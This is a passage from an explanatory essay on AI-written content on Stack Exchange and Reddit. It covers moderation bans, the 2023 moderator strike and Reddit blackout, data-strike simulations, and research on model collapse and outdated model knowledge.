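The company also had indirect evidence against the moderators' decisions. Before the company let moderators suspend people for a first AI offence, they suspended about 0.4% of frequent answerers (those posting at least three answers a week) within three weeks. Afterwards they suspended 6.6%. Philippe reasoned that if all the suspended people had used AI, Stack Overflow should have received at least 330 AI answers a week, but the company estimated that it was receiving only 70 to 100.

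That estimate came from the drafts the site saves automatically while someone types. A person who pastes a finished answer leaves few drafts, so an unusual number of answers with few drafts suggests AI use. But people leave more drafts if they edit a pasted answer on the site or retype it to avoid suspicion. The company had checked the method when AI use was at its peak, and Philippe acknowledged that a later change in behaviour could have hidden some AI answers. The gap between 330 and 100 is a reason to suspect that moderators made many mistakes, but it doesn't give their error rate.

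Some groups may be at greater risk of false accusations. The May 2023 policy cites research in which detectors misjudged 45% to 80% of texts by non-native English speakers. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for AI use as expected from their share of participation, and users in the United States received 0.6 times as many. The company saw this as bias, but a commenter replied that AI might be more popular in some countries, and the figures fit either explanation.

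*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that a detector flagged posts in subreddits about autism more often than posts elsewhere. The researchers assumed that autistic people wrote the posts in those subreddits. They also used a detector that OpenAI built for GPT-2, a model from 2019, so the result may not apply to newer detectors.

### Words that language models overuse

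Traces of AI are easier to find in millions of answers together than in any single one. Liu counted uses of 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial", "ensure" and "furthermore", in 3.8 million answers posted on 170 Stack Exchange sites (not Stack Overflow) between January 2019 and March 2024. Liu took the words from earlier studies and finalized the list before reading any of the answers.

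From the second quarter of 2023, the words appeared about 14% more often than their earlier trend predicted. To see whether this could be chance, Liu made 1,000 comparison lists, replacing each word with an ordinary one that had been about equally common. The largest rise among these lists was about 7%. Other formal words, such as "however" and "significant", ended slightly below their trend when each site counted equally, so people probably hadn't just started writing more formally. "Ensure" contributed a good deal to the rise, but the other words still rose by 10%.

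The 14% can't be read as the share of answers written by AI, because 5.6% of answers already contained at least one of the words in 2021 and 2022. To estimate the AI-written share from the increase, Liu would need to know how often the words appear in AI answers on these sites.

The rise also varied widely between sites. Liu compared 15 site characteristics, and the best predictor of the rise was the share of answers that someone had edited within 30 days, measured before ChatGPT's release. On the least edited third of sites, use of the words rose by about 29% relative to the comparison lists. It rose by about 8% on the middle third and not at all on the most edited third. The largest increases were on small technical sites, such as those for the shopping software Magento and the cryptocurrency Monero. There was no increase on Skeptics, where people check doubtful claims.

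Three other results count against the explanation that careful volunteers kept AI text out. First, the pattern was stronger among answers nobody had edited, so editors did not produce it by removing the words. Second, it followed how often authors edited their own answers, and once Liu took that into account, edits by other people explained little more of it. Third, deletions of answers posted after ChatGPT's release rose less on heavily edited sites, although the records before September 2023 are too incomplete to rule out early deletions.

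People who keep revising their answers may prefer to write them without AI. The sites also serve different purposes. On many of the least edited ones, someone writes an answer once to solve a particular problem with a product, and AI may have been more useful and acceptable there. Liu had no data on who used AI or which sites had banned it, so the study can't show whether people on heavily edited sites used AI less or whether the bans had any effect.

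On sites with a lot of code, people who posted both before and after ChatGPT's release also seemed to use the words more, though this estimate is less certain. They may have used AI to write or polish their answers, or picked up the words from reading its output.

Liu didn't plan to study editing and found the pattern while comparing site characteristics, so it is more likely to be due to chance. But the pattern didn't appear in data from before ChatGPT, and it usually reappeared when Liu split the sites at random into two halves. If AI text is concentrated on lightly edited sites, a developer who treats the Stack Exchange network as one source will get much more of it from some sites than from others. Liu didn't measure accuracy, so the answers on those sites may be better or worse than before.

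### What happened after sites banned AI text

To study the bans, Ma and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare 15 Stack Exchange sites that announced one between December 2022 and April 2023 with 85 similar sites that had no ban in that period.

After the bans, people asked about 13% more questions than expected, and each question received about as many answers as before. But the share of questions with an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points, about a fifth of the 16.3% average. Ma and colleagues call the effect double-edged because a ban attracted questions but made askers less likely to quickly get an answer that satisfied them.

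These changes all came from sites about subjects other than science and technology, such as culture and everyday life. The number of questions on those sites rose by about 25%, and the share with a quickly accepted answer fell by 6.7 percentage points. The science and technology sites showed no significant change. In one alternative analysis, designed for bans that start on different dates, the results for all sites together were no longer significant, but those for the non-technical sites still were. These results therefore provide little evidence about programming sites, which are the focus of most concern about training data.

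To explore the reasons, Ma and colleagues had two people rate ChatGPT's answers to 1,612 older questions. After the bans, questions increased on sites where ChatGPT was less reliable, which fits the idea that people value human answers most where AI does badly. On sites where ChatGPT was more reliable, answers were accepted quickly less often, which fits the idea that answerers had been using it to work faster. People also wrote longer and more personal questions after the bans, which may take longer to answer.

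A slower accepted answer isn't necessarily worse, since some of the fast answers before the bans may have been AI-written and wrong without the asker noticing. Ma and colleagues did not measure whether the answers became more accurate. The period before each ban was also short, typically about five weeks, and the first weeks after ChatGPT's release were unusual on every site.

The bans seem to have reduced AI text. A detector flagged 3.6% of the study's about 230,000 answers as AI-written. That share fell sharply on sites with bans and rose slightly on the others. The detector's mistakes should affect both groups of sites about equally, unless the bans also changed how people wrote.

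Stack Overflow's own ban is harder to study because it came soon after ChatGPT's release. *Unraveling the Impact* compares the site with the subreddit AskProgramming. Relative to the subreddit, Stack Overflow's answers became longer and more complex after the ban and received more upvotes, but people posted fewer questions and answers. ChatGPT may have caused much of the fall in posts, because it was drawing questions away from Stack Overflow at the time, while programming subreddits saw no comparable drop.

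### How much text AI writes

In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a detector and applied it to Reddit, the question-and-answer site Quora and the blogging site Medium. They measured its false-positive rate, the share of human texts it wrongly flagged, separately for each site. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) covers 2,909 new English articles and uses two detectors set to flag about 1% of older articles.

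| Site and date | Type of text | Flagged as AI | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora, October 2024 | Answers | 38.95% | 1.36% |
| Medium, October 2024 | Articles | 37.03% | 1.82% |
| English Wikipedia, August 2024 | New articles | up to 5% | about 1% |
| Reddit, July 2024 | Comments | 2.45% | 1.70% |

The share a detector flags includes its mistakes, which this formula removes:

**AI-written share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (share of AI text caught − false-positive rate)**

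If the detectors caught all AI text, the estimated share of AI text would be about 38% for Quora, 36% for Medium, 4% for new Wikipedia articles and 0.8% for Reddit. In that case, about two-thirds of the flagged Reddit comments would be human-written. If the detectors missed some AI text, all four figures would be higher.

Quora and Medium had far more AI text than Reddit, but moderation is only one possible reason. Both have paid some of their writers, which gives people a motive to post in bulk, and a long article is a more obvious use for AI than a short comment. The Wikipedia figure covers only articles created that month, so the share in the whole encyclopedia was much lower.

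The share of AI-written comments also varies between subreddits, which Reddit-wide averages don't show. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, examined 51 large subreddits from 2022 to 2024. They excluded short comments, where detectors are less reliable, leaving about 9 million of 38 million comments. They counted a comment as AI-written only if the detector was at least 99% confident. The share flagged was usually very low but reached 6.3% on r/askscience in July 2023 and 8.5% on r/teenagers in February 2023. On r/politics it never exceeded 1.3%.

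La Cava and colleagues describe the level of flagged comments in r/teenagers as high throughout the study. The study began almost a year before ChatGPT's release, so some of these comments may be human writing that the detector misjudged.

Reddit comments flagged as AI-written received scores similar to those of human comments, and in a few cases higher ones, so a developer can't assume that keeping only highly voted comments removes AI text. This matters if training on model output harms later models. On Medium, by contrast, Sun and colleagues found that articles classified as human-written received more likes and comments than those classified as AI-written.

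*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) uses 223,775 comments from 149 communities to compare trends in AI-written comments between communities where people seek information and other communities. One detector suggested that AI-written comments had fallen by 5.7% in the information-seeking communities relative to the others, while a second showed no such fall. Neither showed AI-written comments rising faster there. But the comparison would not detect an equal increase in both kinds of community.

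None of these studies measures how much AI text volunteers remove. Researchers could run the same detector on a subreddit's comments when they are posted and again on those that remain a month later. La Cava and colleagues used archived Reddit data, which may include comments that moderators later removed, so a snapshot taken after moderation could contain less AI text than they found.

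## Moderator strikes, blackouts and deletion protests

In June 2023, many of the volunteers who had been removing AI-written posts from Stack Exchange stopped work. A week later, Reddit moderators closed thousands of subreddits, and in 2024 some Stack Overflow users deleted or defaced their own answers. The Stack Exchange strikers won most of what they asked for. But nobody has shown that any of these protests changed a language model, and even their effects on the sites are poorly measured.

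### The Stack Exchange strike

On 29 May 2023, Stack Exchange's owner privately told moderators to stop suspending people for posts they suspected AI had written. A public version followed the next day. It asked moderators to apply a "very strict standard of evidence" before suspending anyone, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023). Moderators objected that the private version went further and that they weren't allowed to publish it. The company's reason for the policy was the risk of false accusations. Stack Overflow's ban on AI-written answers remained, but the strikers said they could now enforce it only in rare cases.

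The policy came when trust in the company was already low. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 14 current and former users, moderators and employees, and on 2,070 messages about the dispute. Many people traced their distrust to 2019, when the company removed a well-known moderator without warning. One former moderator thought the same AI problem would not have caused a strike in 2015.

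The strike began on 5 June. Moderators who signed its open letter said they would stop closing posts and handling flags, among other work. Some ordinary users stopped asking, answering and voting. DevClass reported that the volunteers behind SmokeDetector, a program that finds spam across the network, also switched it off.

By mid-June, the strikers reported that 113 of the network's 538 moderators (21%) had signed the letter. Tech Newsday's *Stack Overflow moderators strike over limited authority to remove AI-generated content* (2023) put the number on strike at 15 out of 24, a much higher share, apparently counting Stack Overflow alone. A moderator told Wu and colleagues that a small site could manage for five days without moderators, but Stack Overflow's queues would fill up immediately.

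There is little evidence of how large the moderation backlog got. Wu and colleagues write that spam and unreviewed posts quickly accumulated, but give no numbers. *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) shows a dip in the number of questions closed during the strike and includes a moderator's screenshot of the flags waiting for attention. It doesn't compare Stack Overflow with a similar site, and closures would probably have fallen somewhat anyway because people were already asking fewer questions.

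The moderators' absence alone would also not easily explain a large dip in closures. On Server Fault in 2022, moderators made only about 11% of closures. If Stack Overflow was similar, a large dip would mean that ordinary users had stopped voting to close questions too.

As the strike ended, one user wrote on Meta Stack Exchange that spam had been noticeably worse for about two months, and another warned that new flags might wait a long time because the queue was already long. Both people knew the sites well, but neither gave a count. No one seems to have measured whether answers got worse, or how many AI-written answers from those weeks are still up. The open letter's signatures are public, so a researcher could compare sites where most moderators went on strike with sites where few did.

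The two sides reached an agreement on 2 August. The company withdrew the May policy and let moderators act on one strong sign of AI use or several weak ones. It kept the list of signs secret at the moderators' request, because people could use it to avoid detection. Moderators didn't have to record the signs each time, but had to be able to explain a decision if staff asked. The company also agreed to warn people about the ban when they pasted text into the answer box. *Reshaping platform governmentality* (Renard, Laaksonen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the strike changed the site's software as well as its procedures. In a poll of moderators, 50 voted to end the strike and none to continue it.

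The strikers had put pressure on the company that ran the site, and AI developers were not a party to the dispute. DevClass reported that the strikers added to their demands the return of the site's data dump, which the company had stopped publishing. Meeting that demand would have made AI training easier. Several contributors told Wu and colleagues that they wanted their answers to stay free for everyone. Publication resumed, but some contributors no longer trusted the company and began sharing copies of the dumps directly between their own computers. Those copies protect the archive from the company but also make it nearly impossible to withhold from AI developers.

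### The Reddit blackout

In April 2023, Reddit announced new terms for its API, the interface that outside programs use to read and write posts. The company wanted AI developers to pay for text they had been copying for free. But the new prices also applied to independent apps, which many moderators relied on for their work. The developer of Apollo, a popular app, shut it down after estimating that it would owe about $20 million a year.

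On 12 June, nearly 7,000 subreddits, including r/funny, r/gaming and r/science, went private in protest, according to *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025). Closures continued on and off for the rest of the month.

Making a subreddit private hides its old posts and stops most people from adding new ones. Stack Exchange moderators could not do this to their sites. A closure limits the collection of training data only while it lasts. A crawler that visited r/science on 12 June would have found almost nothing, but it could have collected the whole forum after it reopened, and older archives already had most of the posts.

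Reddit told moderators of closed subreddits that it would replace them if they refused to reopen, and it removed some of them. In 2024 it began requiring moderators to get its permission before making a public subreddit private. Moderators can still stop work or resign, but they can no longer close a large community on their own. Reddit still warned investors about coordinated shutdowns in its 2025 quarterly report.

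Measurements of spam, abuse or answer quality around the blackout are hard to find and would be hard to interpret. A closed subreddit receives very little spam, so the total on Reddit might have fallen. The disruption may also have spread to communities that stayed open. The climate study's researchers were running an experiment on r/climateskeptics, which didn't join the protest, and they warned that the blackout might still have affected its traffic and discussions.

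What happened afterwards in subreddits that lost experienced moderators matters more for training data. Comparing them with subreddits that closed but kept their moderators would be a reasonable way to study this, since both groups had members angry enough to protest.

### Deleted answers on Stack Overflow

In May 2024, Stack Overflow announced a deal that gave OpenAI access to its questions and answers. Scholtz and colleagues found that the announcement received 1,065 more downvotes than upvotes.

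A smaller number went further, deleting their answers or filling them with gibberish, in one case a long run of the letter h. The company suspended accounts, citing terms under which all contributions are "perpetually and irrevocably licensed to Stack Overflow". Its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, put the number of protesters in the "low hundreds" out of 100 million users, according to ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit*.

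No independent count seems to exist. Comparing the protest with 100 million users also makes it look smaller than it was, since most of those users never write anything. A few hundred prolific contributors could have written a noticeable share of the answers on some subjects.

But the loss across the whole site must have been tiny. If 300 people had each deleted 100 answers and every deletion had lasted, Stack Overflow would have lost 30,000 of its roughly 36 million answers, or less than 0.1%. Many of the changes didn't last. Scholtz and colleagues found a spike in rollbacks by moderators after the announcement, which probably means that these volunteers were restoring other volunteers' defaced answers from the edit history, as they usually do after vandalism. Staff and moderators can still see deleted posts.

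Scholtz and colleagues followed the site until July 2025. Users were still complaining and downvoting then, for example over developer survey questions that some thought were biased in favour of AI. The study describes only two withdrawals, the strike and the 2024 deletions.

### Simulating a data strike

In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data together to weaken a system that learns from it. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes against a film recommender, a program that predicts which films each person will like. Their main dataset had 1 million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. They removed the ratings of randomly chosen strikers, retrained the program and measured how well it worked. They tested 16 strike sizes, from 0.01% to 99% of users, running each 250 times with different strikers.

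Their measure was the share of liked films, those a user had rated at least 4 out of 5, that the program managed to pick out:

**surfaced hits = liked films among the program's top choices ÷ all liked films**

For each person, the program picks as many films as that person liked in their test set. If someone liked six of ten films and five of the program's top six are among them, it scores five out of six possible hits. Strikers still receive recommendations, but only based on each film's average rating, because the program has no data on their tastes. The researchers also simulated boycotts, in which people delete their data and leave, and counted zero hits for each boycotter.

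| Campaign | Surfaced hits |
|---|---|
| None | 77.4% |
| 30% of users strike | 76.7% |
| 30% of users boycott | 53.9% |

The boycott's effect comes mostly from the loss of users, since a service that loses 30% of its users loses about 30% of its hits. The strike's effect is much smaller, but it wiped out half of the advantage that personalised recommendations had over average ratings, which was only 1.4 percentage points. A strike by 37.5% of users made the program no better than a method introduced in 1999. The researchers argue that small differences like these can be worth a great deal of money to a company such as Netflix.

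The researchers repeated the test on a dataset with 20 times as many ratings. A strike by 30% of users removed 37% of the benefit of personalisation, compared with 50% in the smaller dataset. Users who did not join the strike lost only 4.2%, compared with 25.4% before. Their loss reached the earlier level only when 77% of users went on strike. With so many ratings, plenty of the remaining users had tastes like the strikers', and the program could learn from them instead.

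Most of the lost benefit came from the strikers' own recommendations getting worse. Strikers lost all their personalisation, so a 30% strike would remove roughly 30% of the total benefit even if other users were unaffected. In the larger dataset, the other 70% of users lost 4.2% of their benefit, which adds only about 3 points. A strike against a language model would not cause strikers this kind of loss, because the model can answer a programming question without having seen anything the person asking has written.

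The remaining effect is the loss of shared training data, and small strikes have little effect on this because additional data brings diminishing returns. Suppose a model's error rate halves each time its training data grows tenfold. Removing 1% of the data at random would then raise the error rate by about 0.3%, removing 10% would raise it by about 3%, and removing half would raise it by about 23%.

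Strikes by people with similar interests tended to hurt similar users more than everyone else. When half of the women in the smaller dataset went on strike, recommendations got 0.38% worse for the other women and 0.09% worse for everyone else. A strike by half of the horror fans hurt other horror fans about seven times as much as it hurt other people. There were exceptions. For example, a strike by half of the artists slightly improved recommendations for the other artists.

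If something similar is true of language models, a few dozen experts on an obscure database could harm a model's answers about that database more than thousands of Python programmers could harm its answers about Python, because hardly anyone else would have explained what the database experts did. As far as I know, nobody has tested this by removing a group of contributors from a language model's training data.

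### Why deletion is weak against language models

*Data Leverage*, by Vincent, Li and colleagues (2020), distinguishes between strikes that withhold new data and strikes that delete old data. Deletion works only if the company retrains its models or has to discard them. Otherwise the company loses the data but keeps what its models learned from it. The paper cites a 2021 case in which the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete both customers' photos and the facial recognition models trained on them.

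Volunteers on Stack Overflow have a much weaker position than those customers. They released their answers under an irrevocable Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone reuse the text on certain conditions. Some contributors argue that AI developers break the condition about giving credit, but that argument concerns how developers use existing copies and would not remove them. Old dumps and web crawls still contain answers that contributors deleted in 2024. Developers can keep using such copies for years, as Hugging Face's 2023 copy of Wikipedia shows.

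Timing also helps developers. A company can retrain a film recommender every night, but it pretrains a large language model much less often and may use snapshots that are already months old. A nine-week strike could begin and end between two snapshots. Deletion has an immediate effect only on retrieval, and only if the system has no stored copy.

### When volunteers stop moderating

A moderation strike leaves the good answers in place but lets more bad ones in. The simulations of data strikes only remove data, so they can't show how the extra bad answers affect a model.

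The formula for errors in a snapshot gives a rough estimate of how a strike would affect the text. On the invented site, a snapshot contains about 1,010 errors, nearly all of them long-lasting. Volunteers normally catch 99 of the errors added each hour within minutes, so only about 10 of these appear in a snapshot. If a strike let each of them last ten hours, a snapshot would contain 990, and the total would nearly double. New snapshots would return to normal once the volunteers came back and cleared the backlog.

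A short strike should matter mainly to developers who copy the site while it is going on, because returning moderators can delete obvious advertisements as they work through the queue. But a bad AI-written answer that looks plausible may never be flagged, and could stay up permanently and enter later copies too. The lack of figures for June and July 2023 is especially unfortunate because the dispute was about plausible AI-written answers.

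Deliberately harmful data can affect a model more than missing data. Vincent and colleagues treat supplying such data as a separate form of protest, data poisoning, and cite experiments in which altering less than 1% of a training set, or 3% in another case, meaningfully changed a classifier's performance. Deleting 1% of the data at random would usually do very little. But the attackers in those experiments designed their data to cause harm. Ordinary spam isn't designed that way, and a developer's quality filter would remove much of it. The gibberish that Stack Overflow users posted in 2024 was even easier to spot. If a company can find and delete the poisoned data, the protest has no more effect than a deletion strike, and Stack Overflow's moderators could also restore the original answers.

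It is therefore unclear whether losing 10,000 deleted answers would harm a model more than training on 10,000 bad ones that moderators would normally have removed. No experiment has compared the two. Scholtz and colleagues suggest that a lack of curation could make training data worse in the long run, but leave the effect on models to future research.

A moderation strike is also harder to direct at AI developers, who may never notice the spam and wrong answers that readers see immediately. The strike gives volunteers power over the company that runs the site, which needs those readers, but it mostly harms people the volunteers had wanted to help.

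### Withholding new answers

Withholding new posts is the one form of protest that archives can't undo, because no copy exists of an answer that was never written. No licence or rule prevents it. It takes effect slowly, since a model can still learn about older software from older answers, and it fails as soon as someone else publishes the same information.

In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue that this problem affects everyone who produces information. Copying costs almost nothing, so a single person who withholds something has little bargaining power. They propose that producers pool their information in organisations that negotiate with AI companies for them, and stop publishing it in ways that let those companies take it without negotiating. One obstacle is competition law, which might treat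 such a group as a cartel.

Another obstacle for volunteer communities is that many contributors want their work to be public. The Stack Exchange strikers demanded the return of a free data dump, and an organisation that restricted access to new answers would offer them roughly the opposite. It would also have to keep out people who wanted a quick answer and had no interest in AI policy.

Some contributors moved to Codidact, a non-profit question-and-answer site that asks certain crawlers to stay away. One of Wu and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that the request stops only companies that choose to comply. It was also hard to get enough people to move, and the same interviewee said that communities fragment rather than migrate.

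Diminishing returns favour small sites. In *Data Leverage*, Vincent and colleagues note that a group too small to hurt a large system by leaving can still greatly improve a small competitor by joining it. Losing a few dozen good contributors would barely affect an archive of 36 million answers, but the same people could make a large difference to a site with only a few thousand. That might give people a better place to ask questions, even if it didn't affect any existing model.

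The fall in questions since ChatGPT's release has reduced new posts on Stack Overflow far more than any organised protest has.

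## Whether a shrinking supply of public answers makes models less reliable

Suppose a database update in 2027 makes backups fail without an error message. In 2014, somebody would probably have asked about such a fault on Stack Overflow within days, and the answer would have been in the next snapshot. Now a programmer may work out the fix in a private conversation with an AI system, and a model trained later on public text would learn nothing from that conversation. If that model gave a confident wrong answer and people published it, later models could learn the mistake.

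The strongest case for harm is that models become less reliable as the supply of public answers shrinks. Stack Overflow's *Why community-validated data matters more than ever* makes a version of this case, arguing that the quality of training data now limits models more than their size does. It reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered fewer than half of a set of unseen Stack Overflow questions. But Stack Overflow sells this kind of data, and both models date from 2024.

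The company also says the number of advanced questions on the site has doubled since 2023. That is hard to believe, because if the Python figures from Han and colleagues hold for the whole site, the number probably fell sharply even as advanced questions grew as a share of the total.

### How fast models go out of date

To test the effect of old training text, Longpre and colleagues built four versions of the web dataset C4, from crawls up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each. They then trained each model further on five tasks involving news, tweets and scientific papers, and tested it on examples from different years.

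Scores fell by an average of 0.41 points for each year between the pretraining text and the test. The loss was largest on the two news tasks, at 0.59 and 0.73 points a year. Further training on examples from the same year as the test did not remove it. Scores fell more when the test was newer than the pretraining text than when it was older. A model with 20 million parameters showed no clear loss, perhaps because it was too small to learn time-specific details.

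At that rate, the drop over five years would be small, about 2 points. But a model can summarise a news article fairly well even if its training data doesn't include the result of the last election, so these tasks probably understate the effect on questions about recent facts. The older models also lacked everything written after their cutoff, not just forum answers, so losing forums alone should have a smaller effect wherever other sites cover the same events.

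Developers can also update a finished model. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) describes six models that were trained further on text published after their cutoffs. Five of them also improved on questions about earlier news, so learning new facts did not generally make the models forget old ones. This method works only if somebody has published the new facts.

### Software that changed after training

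Software is a harder test, because one renamed function can stop a whole program. *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, by two Google engineers (Schmid and McDonald, 2026), describes testing Google's models on 117 requests for code that used the company's software kit for Gemini. An answer failed if it used an old version of the kit. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash each passed 6.8% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 28%. With a short guide and access to the current documentation, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 96.6%, according to Google.

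A shortage of volunteers can't explain the low scores, because Google had documented the new kit itself. The models' knowledge was fixed at an earlier date, and they kept using it.

Other software makers have found similar gains. Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* reports March 2026 results for 12 AI agents on 21 tasks involving Next.js, a framework for building websites. The table shows six of the agents.

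| Model | Without bundled documentation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 86% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 52% | 62% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19% | 52% |

The last column appears to count a task as passed if agents passed it either without the documentation or with it. If so, it can't show tasks on which the documentation made agents do worse, and some of the gain may come from having a second try.

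Agents also have to read the documentation. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports a test on Next.js functions too new to be in the models' training data. Without documentation, the agent passed 53% of the tests. When the documentation was available as an optional tool, the agent did not use it in 56% of cases and still passed only 53%. With an index of the documentation always in its instructions, it passed all of them.

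Even a model that reads about a change may fall back on what it remembers. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models descriptions of 270 changes to Python libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. Among the answers that tried to use the change, 42.55% ran successfully. Adding the full documentation raised this to 66.36%, and asking models to review their own work helped further. Most of the models were small or old, such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini. The best current models do far better on at least some recent software. Nuxt's *AI Agent Evaluations* lists several that score 97% to 100% on tasks for a web framework, but Nuxt doesn't report scores without documentation for comparison.

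Volunteers often answer a question with a few lines of working code, which seems to be a particularly useful form of help. In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) chose 1,670 tasks that each required a new or changed function and that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed three times. They then gave the model different kinds of information about the function.

| Information supplied | Tasks solved |
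|---|---|
| Description of how the function behaves | 3.2% |
| Name and inputs | 43.0% |
| The function's source code | 50.0% |
| Worked examples | 67.2% |
| All of these | 71.4% |

But a language model, not a volunteer, wrote these examples from the documentation, and the researchers ran them where possible to check that they worked. If a function is documented, a developer can therefore produce much of what a forum would have supplied. The model did worse when it had to search for the information among other functions, even when the search found the right one.

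### How a rare fact disappears

The other argument for harm is model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output lose rare information and variety. In a simplified example, this can happen even if every model learns its training text perfectly.

Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts, and one of them gives the fix for an uncommon printer fault. A model learns that one post in 1,000 mentions the fix and writes 1,000 new posts in the same proportions. The next model trains only on those. The chance that none of them mentions the fix is:

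**chance of losing the fact = (1 − share of posts)^(number of new posts)**

A fix that appears in only one of the 1,000 posts has a 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, chance of disappearing in one round. Once it is gone, it can't return, because the next model isn't trained on it. If it remains in a single post, it has the same 37% chance of disappearing in the next round. It may spread to two or three posts, which lowers the risk for a while, but the chance that it has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds, 73% after five and 84% after ten. A fact found in 100 of the 1,000 posts has practically no chance of disappearing in one round.

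Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested the effect of training language models on text generated by earlier models. They trained a model with 125 million parameters on text from Wikipedia, had it continue passages from that text, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated this for several generations. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, rose from 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original text. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance got only slightly worse.

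Later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned a high probability. They also produced some strange text that the first model would never have generated, so errors built up as variety shrank.

### Keeping the human text

In the printer example, each generation of posts replaces the previous one. If the forum instead keeps the original 1,000 posts and adds 1,000 AI-written ones each generation, the fix stays in the archive. In the worst case, only one of the 11,000 posts contains it after ten generations, and a model may still fail to learn something that rare.

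In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. Errors on the original kind of story increased when each model's output replaced the earlier text, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to it. Models trained on equally large sets of purely synthetic text still got worse, though more slowly, so the amount of text explains only part of the difference.

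They also analysed a much simpler model that fits a straight-line relationship to data. If new data replace the old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total keeps growing. If data accumulate, the mistakes of each generation make up a smaller part of the pool, and the extra error from generation *i* is only 1/*i*² as large. The total is then at most:

**1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64 times the first generation's error**

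However, average error can hide the loss of rare details. In another of their experiments, a series of models learned to generate pictures of faces. Even when the researchers kept all the real pictures in the training data, later models mostly stopped producing details such as glasses. The story experiment is also an odd test of human writing, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories.

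The mathematical results also depend on their assumptions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation can prevent collapse under standard statistical conditions, even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also constructs artificial cases in which those conditions fail and collapse happens very quickly despite accumulation.

Choosing which synthetic text to keep can make models better or worse. *SynthSentry* (2026) summarises work in which an automatic check on synthetic text restored the usual benefit of more data, and other work in which human selection moved models towards what people prefer, provided that the selection was reliable. But biased selection can speed up collapse, according to research cited in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026). Voting can also help or hurt. Readers of the invented forum might vote down a fix that doesn't work,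 but a developer who kept only the most popular tenth of posts would probably discard the printer fix, because few people own the printer.

New text on the web mostly adds to older text rather than replacing it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that people don't delete the web's existing text after training a model, and developers have kept their old copies. Schaeffer and colleagues don't expect AI text on the web to cause a catastrophic loss of performance. They do expect models to lose some rare information, but think it is unclear how much or how quickly.

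Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl. After correcting for the errors of AI detectors, they estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. The share had been rising by about 8 percentage points a year since the start of 2025. It was 11.6% on the most central sites, those that other well-connected sites link to most, and 27.5% on the least connected ones. These figures include pages whose owners only used AI to revise the wording, so they don't measure how many pages contain invented content.

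A large body of human text remains for most older subjects, but a program released in 2026 has no such archive. If people publish few first-hand accounts of its faults and AI systems write most of the pages about it, the text about the program could come close to the replacement case, even though the web as a whole does not.

### Better models and fewer questions

An obvious objection to the case for harm is that the harm hasn't appeared in general tests of models. Monthly questions on Stack Overflow have fallen by about 99% from their peak, yet models kept improving through 2026. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The score was five points above the previous best and above the trend Epoch AI had found earlier, when the top score was rising by about 14 points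 a year.

Benchmark scores have kept rising, which suggests that general ability does not depend on a steady flow of new forum answers. But models can still train on the old answers, and benchmarks mostly contain questions whose answers can be marked. Scores could therefore keep rising while models get worse at explaining recent, uncommon problems, such as a printer fault that appeared last month.

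A model can also get better at solving problems without knowing more. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested eight models on 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. Each task involved a built-in function that the instructions did not name. Claude Fable 5 used the right function most often, but in only 35% of its runs, and DeepSeek V4 Flash used it in 8%. In most runs, the models wrote their own version instead. Those runs succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 92% for runs that used the built-in function.

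When the same researchers gave GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap model, extra documentation, it used the built-in functions more often but solved hardly any more tasks. Letting it reason longer raised its success rate from 73% to as much as 89%. On these tasks, better reasoning made up for a good deal of missing knowledge, although someone then has to maintain the extra code.

### What can replace a volunteer's answer

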